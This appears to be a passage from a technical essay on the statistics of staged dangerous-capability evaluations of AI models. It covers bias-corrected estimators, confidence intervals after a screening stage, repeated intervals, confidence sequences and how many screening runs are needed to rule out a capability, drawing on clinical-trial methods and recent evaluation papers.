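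Freidlin and Korn's condition about having half the information matters a great deal because the screen in the worked example provides only a fifth of the planned runs. A screen with 50 of the 100 runs and a cut-off of 8 successes would stop a model with a true success rate of 0.15 about 52% of the time, and report an average score of 0.111 when it did. The lowest 52% of fixed 100-run tests average 0.123, so the gap between the staged and fixed results is 0.012, compared with 0.042 for the 20-run screen. Their reassurance therefore carries over reasonably well to a screen that is half of the evaluation, but a screen that long may not save enough runs to be worth having.

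The trials in their simulations also used O'Brien-Fleming and Haybittle-Peto boundaries, which allow an early stop only on very strong evidence. Two successes in 20 runs is weak evidence that a model's true rate is below 0.15, since a model at exactly 0.15 gets two or fewer successes 40% of the time. If the evaluators stopped only after no successes, the reported score of zero would still be much too low for this model, but they would screen it out only about 4% of the time.

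## Estimators that adjust for the stopping rule

Statisticians have developed several ways to correct a trial's result for its stopping rule. Two outcomes of the worked example show how much these corrections differ. The rule is still 3 successes in the 20 screening runs for promotion, then 80 deep runs, but the models' true success rates are now unknown. In the first outcome, a model succeeds in 1 screening run and the evaluators stop, so the raw score is 0.05. In the second, a model passes the screen and finishes with 14 successes in 100 runs, a raw score of 0.14.

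### Subtracting the average bias

The obvious correction is to work out the unconditional bias and subtract it. The difficulty is that the bias depends on *p*, and evaluators who knew *p* wouldn't need an estimate. Robertson and colleagues describe a way round this that Whitehead proposed in 1986, which is to calculate the bias at the adjusted estimate itself:

adjusted estimate = raw estimate − bias(adjusted estimate)

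The solution is the true rate at which evaluators would, on average, report the number they actually got. In the worked example, the covariance formula for the bias becomes

bias(p) = −136.8 × p³ × (1 − p)¹⁸

The solution is 0.060 for the stopped model and 0.164 for the promoted model. A model with a true rate of 0.060 has a bias of about −0.010, so its reports would average 0.05.

The method does well at reducing unconditional bias, which is its aim. For a model with a true rate of 0.15, it shrinks that bias from −0.025 to about −0.005. But it does little for models that the screen stops, whose average reported rate rises only from 0.074 to 0.090. Most of the improvement comes from raising the average for promoted models from 0.160, which was already slightly too high, to about 0.182.

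Whitehead's method requires the length of the screen, the cut-off and the planned number of deep runs, even if the deep runs never happen. If the evaluators had planned 380 deep runs instead of 80, the adjusted estimate for the stopped model would be 0.062 instead of 0.060. Guo and Liu suggested a shortcut, which is to calculate the bias at the raw score and subtract it once. This gives 0.057 and avoids solving an equation, but it needs the same information.

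### Too high as often as too low

A *median-unbiased* estimate is equally likely to be above or below the true value. To calculate one, statisticians rank every possible outcome of the trial from weakest to strongest, then find the value of *p* that would make the observed outcome the median.

The usual ranking is stage-wise. For a capability screen, this places every stopped result below every promoted one and ranks results within each stage by the number of successes. Only 0 successes ranks below 1 of 20, and everything else ranks above it. Because successes come in whole numbers, the outcomes rarely divide exactly in half, so the answer depends on where the observed result itself goes:

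- If it counts towards the lower half, *p* has to make 0 or 1 successes a 50% chance, which gives 0.083.
- If it counts towards the upper half, *p* has to make 1 or more successes a 50% chance, which gives 0.034.
- If half of its probability goes to each side, the estimate is 0.056.

Evaluators who mainly fear wrongly clearing a model would choose 0.083. The choice matters less for the promoted model because its estimates range only from 0.155 to 0.162.

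After a stop, this calculation uses neither the cut-off nor the number of deep runs, since all promoted outcomes rank above the observed one whatever those numbers are. The method can therefore be used when a developer hasn't published its rule, but it doesn't adjust for the stop. An ordinary 20-run test with 1 success would have the same median-unbiased estimates, and 0.083 is higher than the raw 0.05 only because of how the method treats the tie. Asikanius and colleagues give a similar example, a fictional cancer trial that stops at its first interim analysis and has identical raw and median-unbiased estimates of the treatment effect.

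Stage-wise ranking can also produce strange results for promoted models. Suppose a weak model barely passes the screen with 3 successes in 20 runs, then fails all 80 deep runs. Its 3 successes in 100 runs rank above a stopped model's 2 in 20, and its median-unbiased estimate is about 0.13, more than four times its raw score of 0.03.

Robertson and colleagues found that statisticians can derive median-unbiased estimates for trials that allow unplanned changes. This is an advantage over methods that remove average error exactly, which need boundaries and decision rules fixed in advance.

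### Two unbiased estimates that disagree

The screen score alone has no unconditional bias, but it leaves out the data from a promoted model's deep runs. The *uniformly minimum-variance unbiased estimator* (UMVUE) uses those runs too. Among estimators with no unconditional bias at any value of *p*, it varies least from one evaluation to the next.

The technique behind it, known as Rao-Blackwellisation, replaces the screen score with its average over all the ways the same total could have come about. The promoted model had 14 successes in 100 runs. All the runs have the same chance of success, so every arrangement of those 14 successes among the 100 runs is equally likely, except that the screen must contain at least 3. Exactly 3 fall in the screen in 48% of the permitted arrangements, 4 in 32% and 5 in 14%, with more than that in the rest. The average number in the screen is

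m = Σ x × C(20, x) × C(80, 14 − x) / Σ C(20, x) × C(80, 14 − x) ≈ 3.79

where both sums run from x = 3 to x = 14, and C(20, x) is the number of ways to choose x of the 20 screening runs. The UMVUE is this average divided by the length of the screen, 3.79/20 ≈ 0.190.

For the stopped model there are no deep runs to average over, so the UMVUE is the screen score, 0.05. A model that the developer has wrongly cleared therefore looks as weak as it did without the adjustment. The UMVUE is unbiased overall because its overestimates after promotion offset its underestimates after a stop. For a model with a true rate of 0.15, it averages 0.074 after a stop and 0.202 after promotion, and the average weighted by how often each occurs is exactly 0.15.

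We can instead use an estimate that is right on average among promoted models. The success rate in the deep runs alone is one such estimate, and the same averaging technique makes it less variable. If the screen contained 3.79 of the 14 successes on average, the deep runs contained the other 10.21, which gives an estimate of 10.21/80 ≈ 0.128. This estimator is called the *uniformly minimum-variance conditionally unbiased estimator*, or UMVCUE. Robertson and colleagues note that it exists for Simon's two-stage design.

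The UMVUE raises the promoted model's score from 0.14 to 0.190, while the UMVCUE lowers it to 0.128. Both estimators are unbiased, and both use the same data, stopping rule and intermediate number, 3.79. They must move the score in opposite directions because the raw score is a weighted average of the two estimates, with 20% of the weight on the UMVUE and 80% on the UMVCUE. If the capability threshold corresponds to a success rate of 0.15, the model appears to be above it under the UMVUE and below it under the UMVCUE.

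The gap is widest for models that barely passed the screen. For the weak model with 3 successes in the screen and none in 80 deep runs, the UMVUE is 0.15 and the UMVCUE is 0. The UMVUE is a bad summary of the evidence here. It has to be high to compensate for other, unluckier models whose evaluations were stopped.

The same disagreement appears in a real trial. Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues (2022), in *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II*, reanalysed MUSEC, a trial of cannabis extract for muscle stiffness in people with multiple sclerosis. MUSEC could stop early only for strong evidence of benefit. At the interim analysis, 27 of 101 patients on the extract and 12 of 97 on placebo had found relief, which fell just short of the stopping boundary, so the trial continued. At the end, the proportion of patients with relief was 0.137 higher on the extract than on placebo.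 If we ignore a mid-trial change in the planned sample size, the UMVUE of this difference was 0.128 and the UMVCUE was 0.172.

The adjustment goes in the opposite direction from that in a capability screen because MUSEC would have stopped after a high early result and continued after a lower one. The trial reached its second stage partly because its early results were not high enough to stop it, so conditioning on its having continued raises the estimate.

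Robertson and colleagues also simulated many trials with this design and a true difference of 0.14. The UMVUE averaged 0.14 across all trials, but 0.197 in those that stopped early and 0.106 in those that continued. The researchers see value in both conditional and unconditional estimates but slightly prefer conditional ones, because unconditional estimates tend to be biased once we know when the trial stopped.

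For a promoted AI model, that preference seems right. Readers know that the evaluators ran the deep evaluation, so there is little reason to inflate its result to compensate for evaluations that ended differently. If the developer publishes the two stages separately, readers can also use the deep-run score alone, without knowing the cut-off.

### After a stop, no estimate is right on average

It would be useful to have an equivalent of the UMVCUE for screened-out models, but none exists. The proof is short. Suppose an estimator reports t₀, t₁ or t₂ when a stopped screen contains 0, 1 or 2 successes. Write r for the odds of success, p/(1 − p). Among stopped screens, the three counts occur in the proportions 1 : 20r : 190r². For the average report to equal *p*, which is r/(1 + r), we need

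(1 + r) × (t₀ + 20r × t₁ + 190r² × t₂) = r × (1 + 20r + 190r²)

This has to hold whatever the true rate is, so the coefficients of each power of r must match on both sides. The constant terms give t₀ = 0, the r terms give t₁ = 0.05, and the r² terms give t₂ = 0.10, which are the raw scores. But the r³ terms give t₂ = 1. An estimator can't assign both 0.10 and 1 to the same result, so no estimator is unbiased among stopped evaluations. Ruling out high values of *p* in advance doesn't help, because two polynomials that agree over any interval agree everywhere.

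The impossible requirement comes from very capable models. A model that almost always succeeds would almost never fail this screen, and if it did, it would nearly always have 2 successes, the most a failed screen can contain. An estimator that is right on average for such a model must therefore give an estimate of nearly 100% for 2 successes in 20 runs.

One well-known method does exactly that. The *conditional maximum-likelihood* estimate is the value of *p* that makes the observed result most probable among evaluations that ended at the same stage. For 1 success in a stopped screen, that probability is

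20r / (1 + 20r + 190r²)

It is highest when r² = 1/190, or *p* ≈ 0.068. This looks like a sensible, modest correction to a raw score of 0.05. For 2 successes, the probability is

190r² / (1 + 20r + 190r²)

which keeps rising as *p* rises and has no peak below 1. The evaluators would have to report a true success rate of 100% for a model that failed 18 of its 20 runs.

This is common. When the screen stops a model with a true rate of 0.15, the model has had exactly 2 successes 57% of the time. The conditional estimates after a stop therefore average about 0.59 for this model, while the raw scores average 0.074, which is much closer to the true rate.

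Conditional likelihood fails after a stop because it uses only the probability of the observed number of successes given that the model failed the screen, and ignores what the failure implies about the model. A model with a true rate of 0.50 would fail the screen about once in 5,000 attempts, so a failure is strong evidence that the true rate is lower. After promotion the method works much better, and it gives 0.127 for 14 successes in 100 runs, almost the same as the UMVCUE.

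Berckmoes, Ivanova and Molenberghs (2018) give a similar warning about trials in *Conditional bias reduction can be dangerous*. They analysed a design in which researchers take some measurements, stop if the sum is zero or more, and otherwise take the same number again. The measurements are normally distributed with a true mean of zero. As the sample grows, the average error of the ordinary mean shrinks to zero, but the average error of the conditional estimate is infinite at every sample size. This is because the conditional estimate can be an enormous negative number when a trial stops with a sum just above zero. A success rate must lie between 0 and 1, so its error can't be infinite. But 2 successes in 20 runs is also at the edge of the stopping region, and it pushes the estimate to the most extreme value possible.

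In the fictional cancer trial by Asikanius and colleagues, the conditional correction is less extreme but still much larger than the others. The trial stops early because the new drug appears to slow the disease. The raw hazard ratio is 0.61, so patients on the drug get worse or die at 61% of the rate of the other patients. Whitehead's method changes this to 0.62 and the conditional method to 0.78 (approximate 95% interval 0.45 to 0.98). Asikanius and colleagues cite work by Marschner and colleagues showing that a conditional estimate can suggest no benefit even when a trial stopped because the benefit was clear. Asikanius and colleagues don't consider conditional estimates a good default for reporting trial results.

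This seems to contradict Robertson and colleagues because the two papers illustrate different situations. MUSEC continued to its second stage, while the cancer trial stopped at its first look. In the worked example, too, conditional methods are reasonable after promotion but unreliable after a stop, which is when false clearances happen.

### What the corrections cost

| Estimator | Stopped, 1 of 20 | Promoted, 14 of 100 | What evaluators need to know about the rule |
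|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pooled estimate | 0.05 | 0.14 | Nothing |
| Whitehead | 0.060 | 0.164 | Cut-off and planned runs at both stages, for either outcome |
| Median-unbiased | 0.034 to 0.083 | 0.155 to 0.162 | After a stop, only that low scores cause stops; after promotion, cut-off and runs at both stages |
| UMVUE | 0.05 | 0.190 | After a stop, only that the screen had a fixed length; after promotion, cut-off and runs at both stages |
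| UMVCUE | None exists | 0.128 | Cut-off and runs at both stages |
| Conditional likelihood | 0.068 | 0.127 | Cut-off and length of the screen; after promotion, also the number of deep runs |

A less biased estimate isn't always more accurate, because removing bias can make the estimate vary more. Statisticians often combine bias and variability in the root-mean-square error, which measures the typical size of the total error.

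For a model with a true rate of 0.15, the root-mean-square error over all evaluations is 0.080 for the screen score alone, 0.068 for the UMVUE and 0.060 for the raw pooled estimate. The first two are unbiased but have larger errors than the pooled estimate, which is biased. Whitehead's method, which leaves a little bias, has the smallest error, about 0.057. Robertson and colleagues found a similar pattern in the literature, where bias-adjusted estimates usually have smaller errors than the UMVUE, particularly in small trials.

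The UMVCUE adds less error relative to the raw score if we look only at promoted models. The typical error is about 0.040 for the deep runs alone, 0.038 for the UMVCUE and 0.035 for the raw score. The raw score is too high by 0.010 on average but varies less, and a developer could defend using either it or the UMVCUE. The increase in error was larger in MUSEC. Under an assumed true difference of 0.14, the standard error was 0.071 for the UMVCUE and 0.054 for the raw estimate.

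There may be no existing formula for adjusting results from a screen with a complicated rule, such as promoting a model that does well on any two of five tests. Robertson and colleagues point to resampling methods as a possible solution. Statisticians simulate the whole procedure many times, including its stopping rule, and estimate the bias from the simulated results. Essentially the same program works for many designs, but someone must be able to write down the rule.

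### What happens in practice

Medical researchers have had most of these methods for decades and rarely use them. Robertson and colleagues cite a review of 68 group-sequential trials in leading medical journals. Of these, 46 had stopped early, 28 for futility and 10 for efficacy, and only 3 of the 46 disclosed any correction for bias. A later review of 19 cancer trials that had stopped early found no corrections.

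Their own search covered other kinds of adaptive trial and found that these also rarely reported adjusted estimates. Two of 22 trials that compared several treatments in stages reported one. None of the 17 trials that shifted patients towards the better-performing treatment did, nor did any of the 3 that narrowed the type of patient they enrolled. In 2026, Asikanius and colleagues still described reporting unadjusted results as common practice and saw no consensus on which adjustment to prefer.

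These methods go unused partly because there is little software for them and many researchers don't know they exist. Robertson and colleagues also mention a common belief that the bias is too small to matter, which researchers sometimes hold without checking it for their own design.

There is a more principled reason to leave estimates uncorrected after futility stops. When a trial stops for lack of benefit, nobody claims that the treatment works, so Robertson and colleagues suggest that a biased estimate of its effect may matter less, although it can still mislead people who later combine the results of several trials. This reasoning doesn't carry over to capability evaluations, because developers who followed drug-trial practice would leave the estimate behind their safety claim uncorrected.

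FDA's 2019 guidance on adaptive designs, which Robertson and colleagues quote at length, calls for more than most trials deliver. Under the guidance, drug companies should plan adjusted estimates in advance and report them wherever methods exist. Companies that report unadjusted averages should evaluate how large the bias could be and present the results with suitable cautions. The guidance also says that the bias can affect any outcome correlated with the one that triggered the stop. A capability screen could have this problem if evaluators grade the same 20 runs both as pass or fail and for partial credit. If the pass rate decides whether to stop, the partial-credit score will also tend to be too low after a stop.

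The E20 draft guideline similarly calls for "limited to no bias" in the main estimate of a treatment's effect and says companies should evaluate both bias and variability. For group-sequential trials, it says they should use the available adjustment methods. FDA doesn't recommend a particular estimator in the draft, and Asikanius and colleagues point out that regulatory guidance doesn't separate conditional from unconditional bias. For the promoted model in the worked example, "no bias" could therefore mean 0.190 or 0.128.

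With this much freedom to choose an estimator, people may pick the one that gives the answer they like. Robertson and colleagues recommend naming one adjusted estimate as primary before the trial begins and reporting it next to the raw result. A developer whose model is near a capability threshold has an interest in reporting the lower number, so the same precaution makes sense for capability evaluations.

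They also warn against treating the gap between the raw and adjusted estimates as a measurement of the bias in a particular result. As an alternative, they suggest showing how large the bias would be over a plausible range of true values, and the chance of stopping at each one. After a failed screen, this is probably more useful than any single corrected score. For example, a developer could report 1 success in 20 runs and add that a model with a true success rate of 0.15 would fail the same screen 40% of the time, with an average score of 0.074 when it failed.

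A point estimate, corrected or not, also doesn't show how far off it might be. Under the E20 draft, confidence intervals should achieve their intended coverage, but Robertson and colleagues say it isn't clear how to construct a valid interval for many adjusted estimates. Researchers may have nothing better to report than the standard interval around the raw score.

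## Confidence intervals after a screen

A developer who says that a model is below a capability threshold has to rule out higher success rates, so the upper end of the confidence interval matters more than the estimate. The stopped model in the worked example passed 1 of its 20 screening runs, a raw score of 0.05, and none of the corrected estimates were above 0.083. But the standard exact 95% interval for the same result runs from 0.001 to 0.249, so the data are compatible with a true success rate of 0.15 or 0.20.

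The upper limit of 0.249 is the value of *p* at which a model would have 1 success or fewer in 20 runs exactly 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)²⁰ + 20p(1 − p)¹⁹ = 0.025

A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Developers who care only about the upper end can allow the full 5% there, which gives a one-sided upper limit of 0.216.

### What the ordinary limit guarantees

That calculation treats the screen as an ordinary test of 20 runs. Other confidence intervals take the stopping rule into account, and one of the main methods for computing them gives exactly the same upper limit after a failed screen.

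*Confidence Intervals for Adaptive Trial Designs I* (Robertson, Burnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 176 papers on the subject. One common method uses the same stage-wise ordering as median-unbiased estimation, which ranks every stopped result below every promoted one.

The upper limit is then the value of *p* at which the observed result and all results ranked below it have a combined probability of 2.5%. Only 0 of 20 ranks below 1 of 20, so the equation is the same as above and the limit is still 0.249.

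This limit keeps its promise on average over all evaluations, but it can fail badly among the ones that stopped. A model with a true success rate of 0.25 fails the screen with probability 0.091. That figure consists of 0.003 for no successes, 0.021 for one and 0.067 for two. The upper limits for those three results are 0.168, 0.249 and 0.317, so the first two are below the true rate. The share of stopped evaluations with an upper limit that is too low is therefore

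(0.0032 + 0.0211) / 0.0913 ≈ 0.27

The same misses make up only 2.4% of all evaluations of this model, within the 2.5% allowance. Under stage-wise ordering, the upper limit is too low for this model only in stopped evaluations, which are the ones developers use to support a safety claim.

More capable models are less likely to fail the screen, but their reports are more misleading when they do. A model with a true rate of 0.35 fails the screen about 1.2% of the time. The upper confidence limit after a failed screen is never above 0.317, so the interval reported for that model after a failure always excludes its true rate.

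Clinical trials have the same problem. Robertson, Burnett and colleagues (*Confidence Intervals for Adaptive Trial Designs II*, 2025) simulated the design of MUSEC, a trial of cannabis extract. When they set the true response rates to those observed in MUSEC, 31% of the simulated trials stopped early. Standard 95% intervals contained the true difference in response rates in 94.5% of all trials, but in only 90.7% of those that stopped early. When they changed the true difference so that early stops became rare, coverage among the trials that stopped early could fall below 50%.

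### Intervals that are right among stopped evaluations

An interval with correct coverage among stopped evaluations exists, although a conditionally unbiased estimate does not. We calculate its upper limit by dividing the probability of each success count by the probability of stopping. For 1 success in 20, the limit is 0.806, the value of *p* at which only 2.5% of stopped screens would have 1 success or fewer. For 2 successes, the limit is 1, because every stopped screen has 2 successes or fewer, whatever the true rate.

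These limits are valid but so wide that they are almost useless. Like the conditional estimates, they don't account for how unlikely a highly capable model is to fail the screen. In the MUSEC simulations, the equivalent intervals after an early stop were on average almost six times as wide as the standard ones. Some included values below −1, which are impossible for a difference between two proportions.

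A modified version works much better. It also excludes any true rate at which the observed decision to stop would have had a probability of 2.5% or less. A model with a true rate of 0.317 fails the worked example's screen 2.5% of the time, so the modified interval's upper limit can't exceed 0.317. For 1 success in 20, the upper limit falls from 0.806 to 0.317. Robertson and colleagues prefer the modified interval to the original, particularly after an early stop. In their simulations, it covered the true difference in 97% of stopped trials and was only 8% wider than the standard interval on average. It can occasionally be empty when a trial stops right at the boundary, but that doesn't happen with this screen.

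The restricted limit is still too low in the rarest screen failures, such as when a model with a true rate of 0.35 fails. But for any true rate below 0.317, the upper limit is at or above the true rate in at least 97.5% of stopped evaluations. A reader can also use 0.317 as the upper limit when a developer discloses that a model failed the screen but not how many runs it passed.

Researchers are extending conditional intervals to more complicated trials. *Confidence intervals for two-stage adaptive designs with subpopulation selection* (2026) covers trials that may continue with only some types of patient. Its intervals have guaranteed coverage after each possible interim decision, including a futility stop. Simulations confirm the coverage, but the intervals have to be wider to achieve it.

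### After promotion

Stage-wise ordering is a poor way to set an upper limit for a promoted model. It ranks every stopped result below every promoted one, so the calculation for a promoted model includes the whole probability of a stop. That probability alone is above 2.5% for any *p* below 0.317, so the upper limit can't be lower than 0.317, even if the model fails all 80 deep runs. For the model that finished with 14 successes in 100 runs, the stage-wise limit is about 0.317, compared with an ordinary limit of 0.224.

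An interval computed from the deep runs alone avoids this problem. If 4 of the 14 successes came from the screen, the model passed 10 of its 80 deep runs, and the ordinary exact interval for those runs has an upper limit of 0.218. This interval has at least 95% coverage among promoted models, whatever the screening rule was.

The ordinary upper confidence limit for the pooled runs is also unlikely to fall below the true rate, because the luck that gets a model promoted raises the limit along with the score. For a model with a true rate of 0.25, the limit is too low in only 1.4% of promoted evaluations.

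A developer could therefore report the ordinary limit in either case, but the errors from the two stages add up. For the model at 0.25, stopped evaluations contribute 2.4% and promoted ones 1.3%, for a total of 3.7%, somewhat above the intended 2.5%.

### Repeated confidence intervals

*Repeated confidence intervals* divide the allowed error among the planned looks at the data. The statisticians Christopher Jennison and Bruce Turnbull developed them in the 1980s. The method starts with a test for every possible value of *p*. Each test may reject its value at any planned look, but the total chance of rejecting the true value must be no more than 5%. The interval at each look contains the values not rejected at that look.

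The simplest way to calculate repeated confidence intervals for a screen followed by a deep evaluation is to give each look half of the 5% error rate. Asikanius and colleagues point out that a repeated interval is numerically the same as an ordinary interval at that look's own error level. Evaluators would therefore calculate an ordinary 97.5% interval after the screen and another after all 100 runs. Compared with a 95% interval, this raises the upper limit from 0.249 to 0.279 for 1 success in 20 runs, and from 0.224 to 0.236 for 14 in 100.

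In return, the guarantee no longer depends on anyone following the stopping rule. The chance that at least one of the two intervals misses the true rate is at most 5%, so the evaluators can report whichever one they end up with. This holds even if a manager stops the evaluation after a high score because of a release date, or continues after a low one because an expert is worried. For the model at 0.25, the chance that at least one of the two upper limits is too low is 4.2% with ordinary intervals and 1.4% with repeated ones.

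Repeated intervals therefore suit rules like OpenAI's, which let the Safety Advisory Group stop or continue after any score. The evaluators must fix the number of looks and each look's share of the error in advance, but the shares don't have to be equal. If the screen gets four fifths of the error, the limit for 1 success in 20 is 0.259 and the limit for 14 in 100 is 0.251. A developer that expects to screen out most of its models might prefer that division.

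A repeated confidence interval does not change the point estimate, and Robertson and colleagues note that the method is not tied to a particular estimator. A developer who wants to correct the score has to choose an estimator separately.

Repeated intervals also do not guarantee coverage among stopped evaluations. For the model with a true success rate of 0.25, they reduce the share of stopped reports whose upper limit is too low from 27% to 3.5%, because they put the limit for 1 success above 0.25. For a model at 0.30, the share is about 22% with either method. In the MUSEC simulations, repeated intervals were very cautious after a stop, when they had 99.5% coverage and were about 48% wider than standard intervals. But among trials that continued, their coverage fell as low as 73% when continuing was rare.

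Trial researchers seldom use any of these methods. Robertson and colleagues cite a survey of 425 articles on two-stage trials with a single group of patients, which found that only 2% of the articles reported an adjusted interval. They think repeated intervals may be an exception, at least in trials with planned interim analyses.

### Checking after every run

Repeated intervals still require a planned number of looks. Automated evaluations often produce results one run at a time, and evaluators may want to check them as they arrive and stop when they have seen enough. But if they apply a standard significance test after every observation, with no limit on the number of observations, they will eventually reject the hypothesis even if it is true.

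A *confidence sequence* solves this problem. It is a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true rate, however often the evaluators look at the results. Many confidence sequences rest on *e-processes*, which measure the evidence against a hypothesis as the money held by a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets against it. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler has at most 1 unit on average at any stopping time, so choosing when to stop can't produce a profit on average.

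Suppose evaluators want to reject the hypothesis that a model's true success rate is 0.15 or higher. They start with 1 unit of evidence and compare a rate of 0.15 with a much safer rate of 0.02. After each failed run, they multiply their evidence by 0.98/0.85 ≈ 1.153. After each success, they multiply it by 0.02/0.15 ≈ 0.133. If the true rate is exactly 0.15, the average multiplier is

0.85 × (0.98/0.85) + 0.15 × (0.02/0.15) = 1

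and if the true rate is higher, the average is below 1. A result called Ville's inequality then says that the evidence has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Evaluators can reject the hypothesis at the 5% level as soon as it does.

The evidence reaches 20 after 22 runs if the model has no successes, 37 if it has one and 52 if it has two. Tests with a length fixed in advance would need 19, 30 and 40 runs respectively, so being able to stop at any time requires more runs. For the stopped model with 1 success in 20, the evidence is only about 2. The evaluators can add more runs without invalidating the test, but if they stop there, they have not shown that the model's success rate is below 0.15.

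To turn this into a confidence sequence, evaluators repeat the calculation for every possible value of *p* and keep the values where the evidence against *p* is still below 20. They also have to choose what to bet on. A simple option is to spread the bet evenly over all success rates, which gives an upper limit of 0.342 for 1 success in 20.

The table compares the upper limits of 95% intervals for the three ways to fail the screen. The repeated interval splits the error equally between the two looks.

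| Successes in 20 runs | Ordinary or stage-wise | Repeated | Confidence sequence | Conditional on a stop | Restricted conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.168 | 0.197 | 0.261 | 0.287 | 0.287 |
| 1 | 0.249 | 0.279 | 0.342 | 0.806 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.317 | 0.349 | 0.410 | 1 | 0.317 |

If evaluators really will look only twice, the confidence sequence is needlessly wide. It makes more sense for a screen with no fixed length.

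### Sequential methods in AI evaluation

AI researchers have begun to use these methods, mostly to save money on ordinary benchmarks. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald et al., 2026) applies a group-sequential method from clinical trials to 206 vision-language models and 31 benchmarks. Evaluators test a model in batches and stop when the interval around its score is narrow enough. Accepting a margin of ±2.5 percentage points cut the cost by 80% compared with running the benchmarks in full.

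Arviv and colleagues say that users can stop for any reason and keep the statistical guarantees. As with repeated intervals, this holds only if the number of looks is fixed in advance. Their method also assumes independent observations and an approximately normal test statistic. The normal approximation is reasonable for their experiments, which began with hundreds of examples, but much less so for a short screen of a rare capability. For a model with no successes in 20 runs, the simplest interval based on the normal distribution runs from 0 to 0, which would rule out any chance of success, while the exact upper limit is 0.168.

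In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) construct confidence sequences for a model's average accuracy on a fixed set of questions. They use earlier models' results to predict which questions will be most informative and ask those more often. Bad predictions can make the intervals shrink more slowly, but the intervals remain valid. Picking questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better than the more elaborate rules, partly because the answers to questions that a rule almost never picks need very large weights, which slow the narrowing of the interval.

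Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, considers how to compare systems when the mix of test questions differs from the mix that evaluators care about. If one type of question makes up half of the target mix but evaluators draw it only a quarter of the time, each result of that type counts double. Evaluators can change how often they draw each type as results come in, as long as they set the probabilities before each draw.

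The overall interval gets wider if a developer also wants a separate guarantee for each type of task. In a simplified case where all types are equally important, Hait finds that it widens by a factor of at least the square root of the number of types. With four types of hacking task, it would be at least twice as wide. A developer that needs only one overall rate should therefore say so beforehand and pool the results.

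### When evaluators choose the tests as they go

Expert red-teamers seldom choose prompts with known probabilities. A specialist who gets a worrying answer usually follows up with more questions, and may drop a topic after several refusals. If 6 of 30 such prompts produce dangerous help, the raw rate is 0.20, but it doesn't estimate the success rate for any definable set of prompts, so widening the confidence interval won't help.

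*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) concludes that results from freely chosen cases can't be used to test a model's average performance. It proposes testing two hypotheses instead. The first is that the model has no "failure mode", meaning a sufficiently common type of input on which its average performance falls below a set standard. The second is that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within a given budget and keep choosing cases from it.

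An e-process measures the evidence against each hypothesis as the audit runs. Rejecting the first hypothesis shows that a failure mode exists, while rejecting the second shows that the model passed this particular audit. The auditor can pick new types of input and decide when to stop without raising the chance of a false conclusion above its limit. Zhou and colleagues report that their tests sometimes reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations.

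For dangerous capabilities, a failure mode could be a type of request on which the model gives harmful help too often. Finding one is informative however the auditor found it, but a pass is harder to interpret because a weak auditor may have looked in the wrong places. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass shows the model is robust in general only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any failure mode that exists, and only as the budget grows without limit. Few red teams could show that their strategy meets the first condition.

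In staged evaluations, a red team's success rate shouldn't go into the pooled estimate. Developers can pool results from the screen and the deep runs only if both sample the same tasks in a known way.

### How long the screen should be

Developers can avoid many of these difficulties by making the screen long enough to support the claim they intend to make. If a model has a true success rate of *p*, the chance that it fails every one of *n* runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To exclude a rate of 0.10 at the one-sided 95% level, that chance has to be 5% or less:

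n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.90) ≈ 28.4

The screen therefore needs 29 runs without a success. With only 20 runs and no successes, the one-sided upper limit is 0.139.

A rule that allows no successes will promote many harmless models. A model with a true success rate of 0.02 succeeds at least once in 29 runs about 44% of the time. Allowing one success and extending the screen to 46 runs lowers that to 23%, and allowing two successes in 61 runs lowers it to 12%. The table gives the number of runs needed to exclude four different true success rates.

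| Successes allowed | To exclude 0.15 | To exclude 0.10 | To exclude 0.05 | To exclude 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 30 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 40 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

The screen in the worked example clears a model that has fewer than 3 successes in 20 runs. If the capability threshold is 0.15, the screen should have had 40 runs. With the same cut-off, that would reduce the chance of falsely clearing a model at 0.15 from 40% to just under 5%. Reports that stopped at the screen would be much rarer for that model, but their one-sided upper limits would still be below its true success rate.

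The success rate that an evaluation needs to rule out depends on the threat. An attacker who can easily retry may not need a high success rate. If a model breaks into a system in 5% of independent attempts, 50 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success. Ruling out a rate of 0.10 therefore gives little assurance against that kind of threat.

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi test claims that a capability is absent by trying to reject the hypothesis that the model's success rate is at or above a safety threshold. Their exact test calculates the probability that a model exactly at the threshold would do as badly as the observed model, or worse. With a threshold of 0.15, that probability is 3.9% for no successes in 20 runs, 18% for one success and 40% for two. At the usual 5% level,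 only a model with no successes is shown to be below the threshold, although the screen would end testing in all three cases.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited negative results were statistically underpowered, because the evaluations had too few runs for the thresholds that their policy claims implied. The models may still have lacked the dangerous capabilities, but the tests were too small to justify saying so.

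They also derive a sequential test that needs up to 40% fewer runs on average when the capability is absent. It uses the sequential probability ratio test, which multiplies likelihood ratios as in the example with 0.15 and 0.02. Evaluators can clear a model after 22 runs without a success, and a model with a true rate of 0.02 has a 64% chance of reaching that point. A fixed test that clears models with up to two successes would use 40 runs on every model. The saving therefore comes mostly from the weakest models, which a screen is meant to clear quickly.

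For developers that test several capabilities at once, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi include corrections for multiple tests. The simplest, Bonferroni, divides the allowed error by the number of capabilities. For five capabilities and an overall error of 5%, each test gets 1%, and excluding a rate of 0.10 takes 44 clean runs instead of 29.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, by contrast, recommends lenient corrections because strict ones can hide real risks. The two recommendations are compatible because they concern different null hypotheses. In a typical uplift study, the null hypothesis is that the model gives no help, so a strict correction makes danger harder to detect. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the null hypothesis that the model is dangerous, and a strict correction then makes it harder to declare the model safe.

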